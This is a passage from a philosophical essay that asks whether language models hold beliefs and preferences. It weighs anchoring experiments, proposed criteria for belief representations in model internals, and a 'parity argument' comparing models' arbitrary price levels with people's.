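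Whether a system responds to reasons is easier to test. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people are obliged to revise their beliefs in the face of strong contrary evidence, and that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. On this argument, a system that could never revise an opinion would have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models do adapt to information in the conversation, even though their parameters stay fixed. In the kettle case, a researcher could tell the model that the change to its prompt was irrelevant, or that the better kettle leaks. A model that responded only to the second message would resemble the student, who responds to a product's quality but not to the irrelevance of her digits.

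Researchers can also examine a language model's internal states. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed four criteria for calling such a state a belief representation. It should be accurate in areas where the model has had a chance to learn, coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's answers. If a researcher found a state that encodes which kettle is better, and it worked the same way for backpacks and keyboards, and altering it reversed which kettle the model priced higher, that would be good evidence that the model believes one kettle is better. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the existing evidence on whether models have beliefs inconclusive.

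These are criteria for belief, and a model could meet all four without caring which kettle it got. Evidence of a preference would have to show that the state leads the model to pursue the better kettle, for instance by giving up something else to get it. Goldstein thinks the lack of such a connection also counts against belief, because beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to produce action, whereas the internal states researchers have identified produce text without any reference to desire. That seems right for simple question answering, but less clearly so for an agent that edits code until its tests pass. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* starts from the similar idea that belief, desire and intention each have a distinct role, and raises doubts about whether current tools can identify those roles reliably.

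The demanding view gives the most plausible answers about both agents, but it has no sharp threshold for how long a preference must last or how many kinds of action it must affect. Schwitzgebel acknowledges this by allowing for in-between cases. Some disputes about models may therefore be about how to use a word, even when everyone agrees about what the models do.

### The parity argument

A critic of AI attitudes might point to the tripled prices and conclude that the model can't really prefer anything. The comparison with people supports a reply:

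1. Some people have preferences among goods even though an irrelevant influence sets the level of their prices.
2. If an arbitrary level doesn't rule out preferences in people, it doesn't by itself rule them out in models.
3. So nobody can deny that a model has preferences on the ground of an arbitrary level alone.

This conclusion removes one objection but gives no positive reason to think the model has preferences. We credit the student with preferences mainly because of everything else we know about her, and the argument gives us no such knowledge about the model.

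One response is that the two orders have different sources. The student ranks the keyboard above the trackball because she would rather have it, while the model reproduces an order it learned from text about what people buy. This fails as an objection to the parity argument, because anyone who makes it is giving a separate reason to deny that the model has preferences, and so concedes that the arbitrary level of its prices was not enough. The response works better against someone who infers that the model has preferences because its prices are as orderly as the student's. The same order is weaker evidence of preference in a system that could have produced it from retail prices.

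Part of the students' order also came from other people's opinions, through the magazines' wine scores, so the contrast between the sources is easy to exaggerate. People learn many of their preferences from others, and this doesn't make those preferences less real. The model's order is more impressive in one respect, because the model could not have been matching its earlier answers, as a student could. But a student also has other dispositions that make a learned ranking her own, and the model may lack these.

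Another response is to deny the first premise, that people's price levels are arbitrary. Rolls of dice had almost no effect on the price people asked for a bottle of wine, so perhaps the students mistook their digits for information. If so, a model whose prices tripled after an openly random number would differ from people in an important way.

This response gives some reason not to attribute dollar valuations to models. People who ignore dice have a more stable idea of what wine is worth to them than a model that follows the dice. But the first premise requires only that *some* people combine an arbitrary level with real preferences, and the null results don't show that nobody does. Several experiments with randomly drawn cards did find an effect. Jurors' awards differ enormously even without an anchor, perhaps because each juror converts anger into dollars in her own way. Even if the student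 did treat her digits as a hint, the resulting price was still arbitrary, and she still preferred the keyboard. The response also assumes that models follow dice, which nobody has established, since the experiment that found large effects on their prices used Social Security numbers.

The parity argument is weaker for beliefs. Few people in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment can have believed the exact percentage they gave. They were guessing, although they may well have believed that Africa has many countries. Likewise, a model whose estimate shifts with an irrelevant number may not believe the figure it gives but still have beliefs about the subject. In both cases, the evidence for those beliefs must come from answers that stay the same when the irrelevant number changes.
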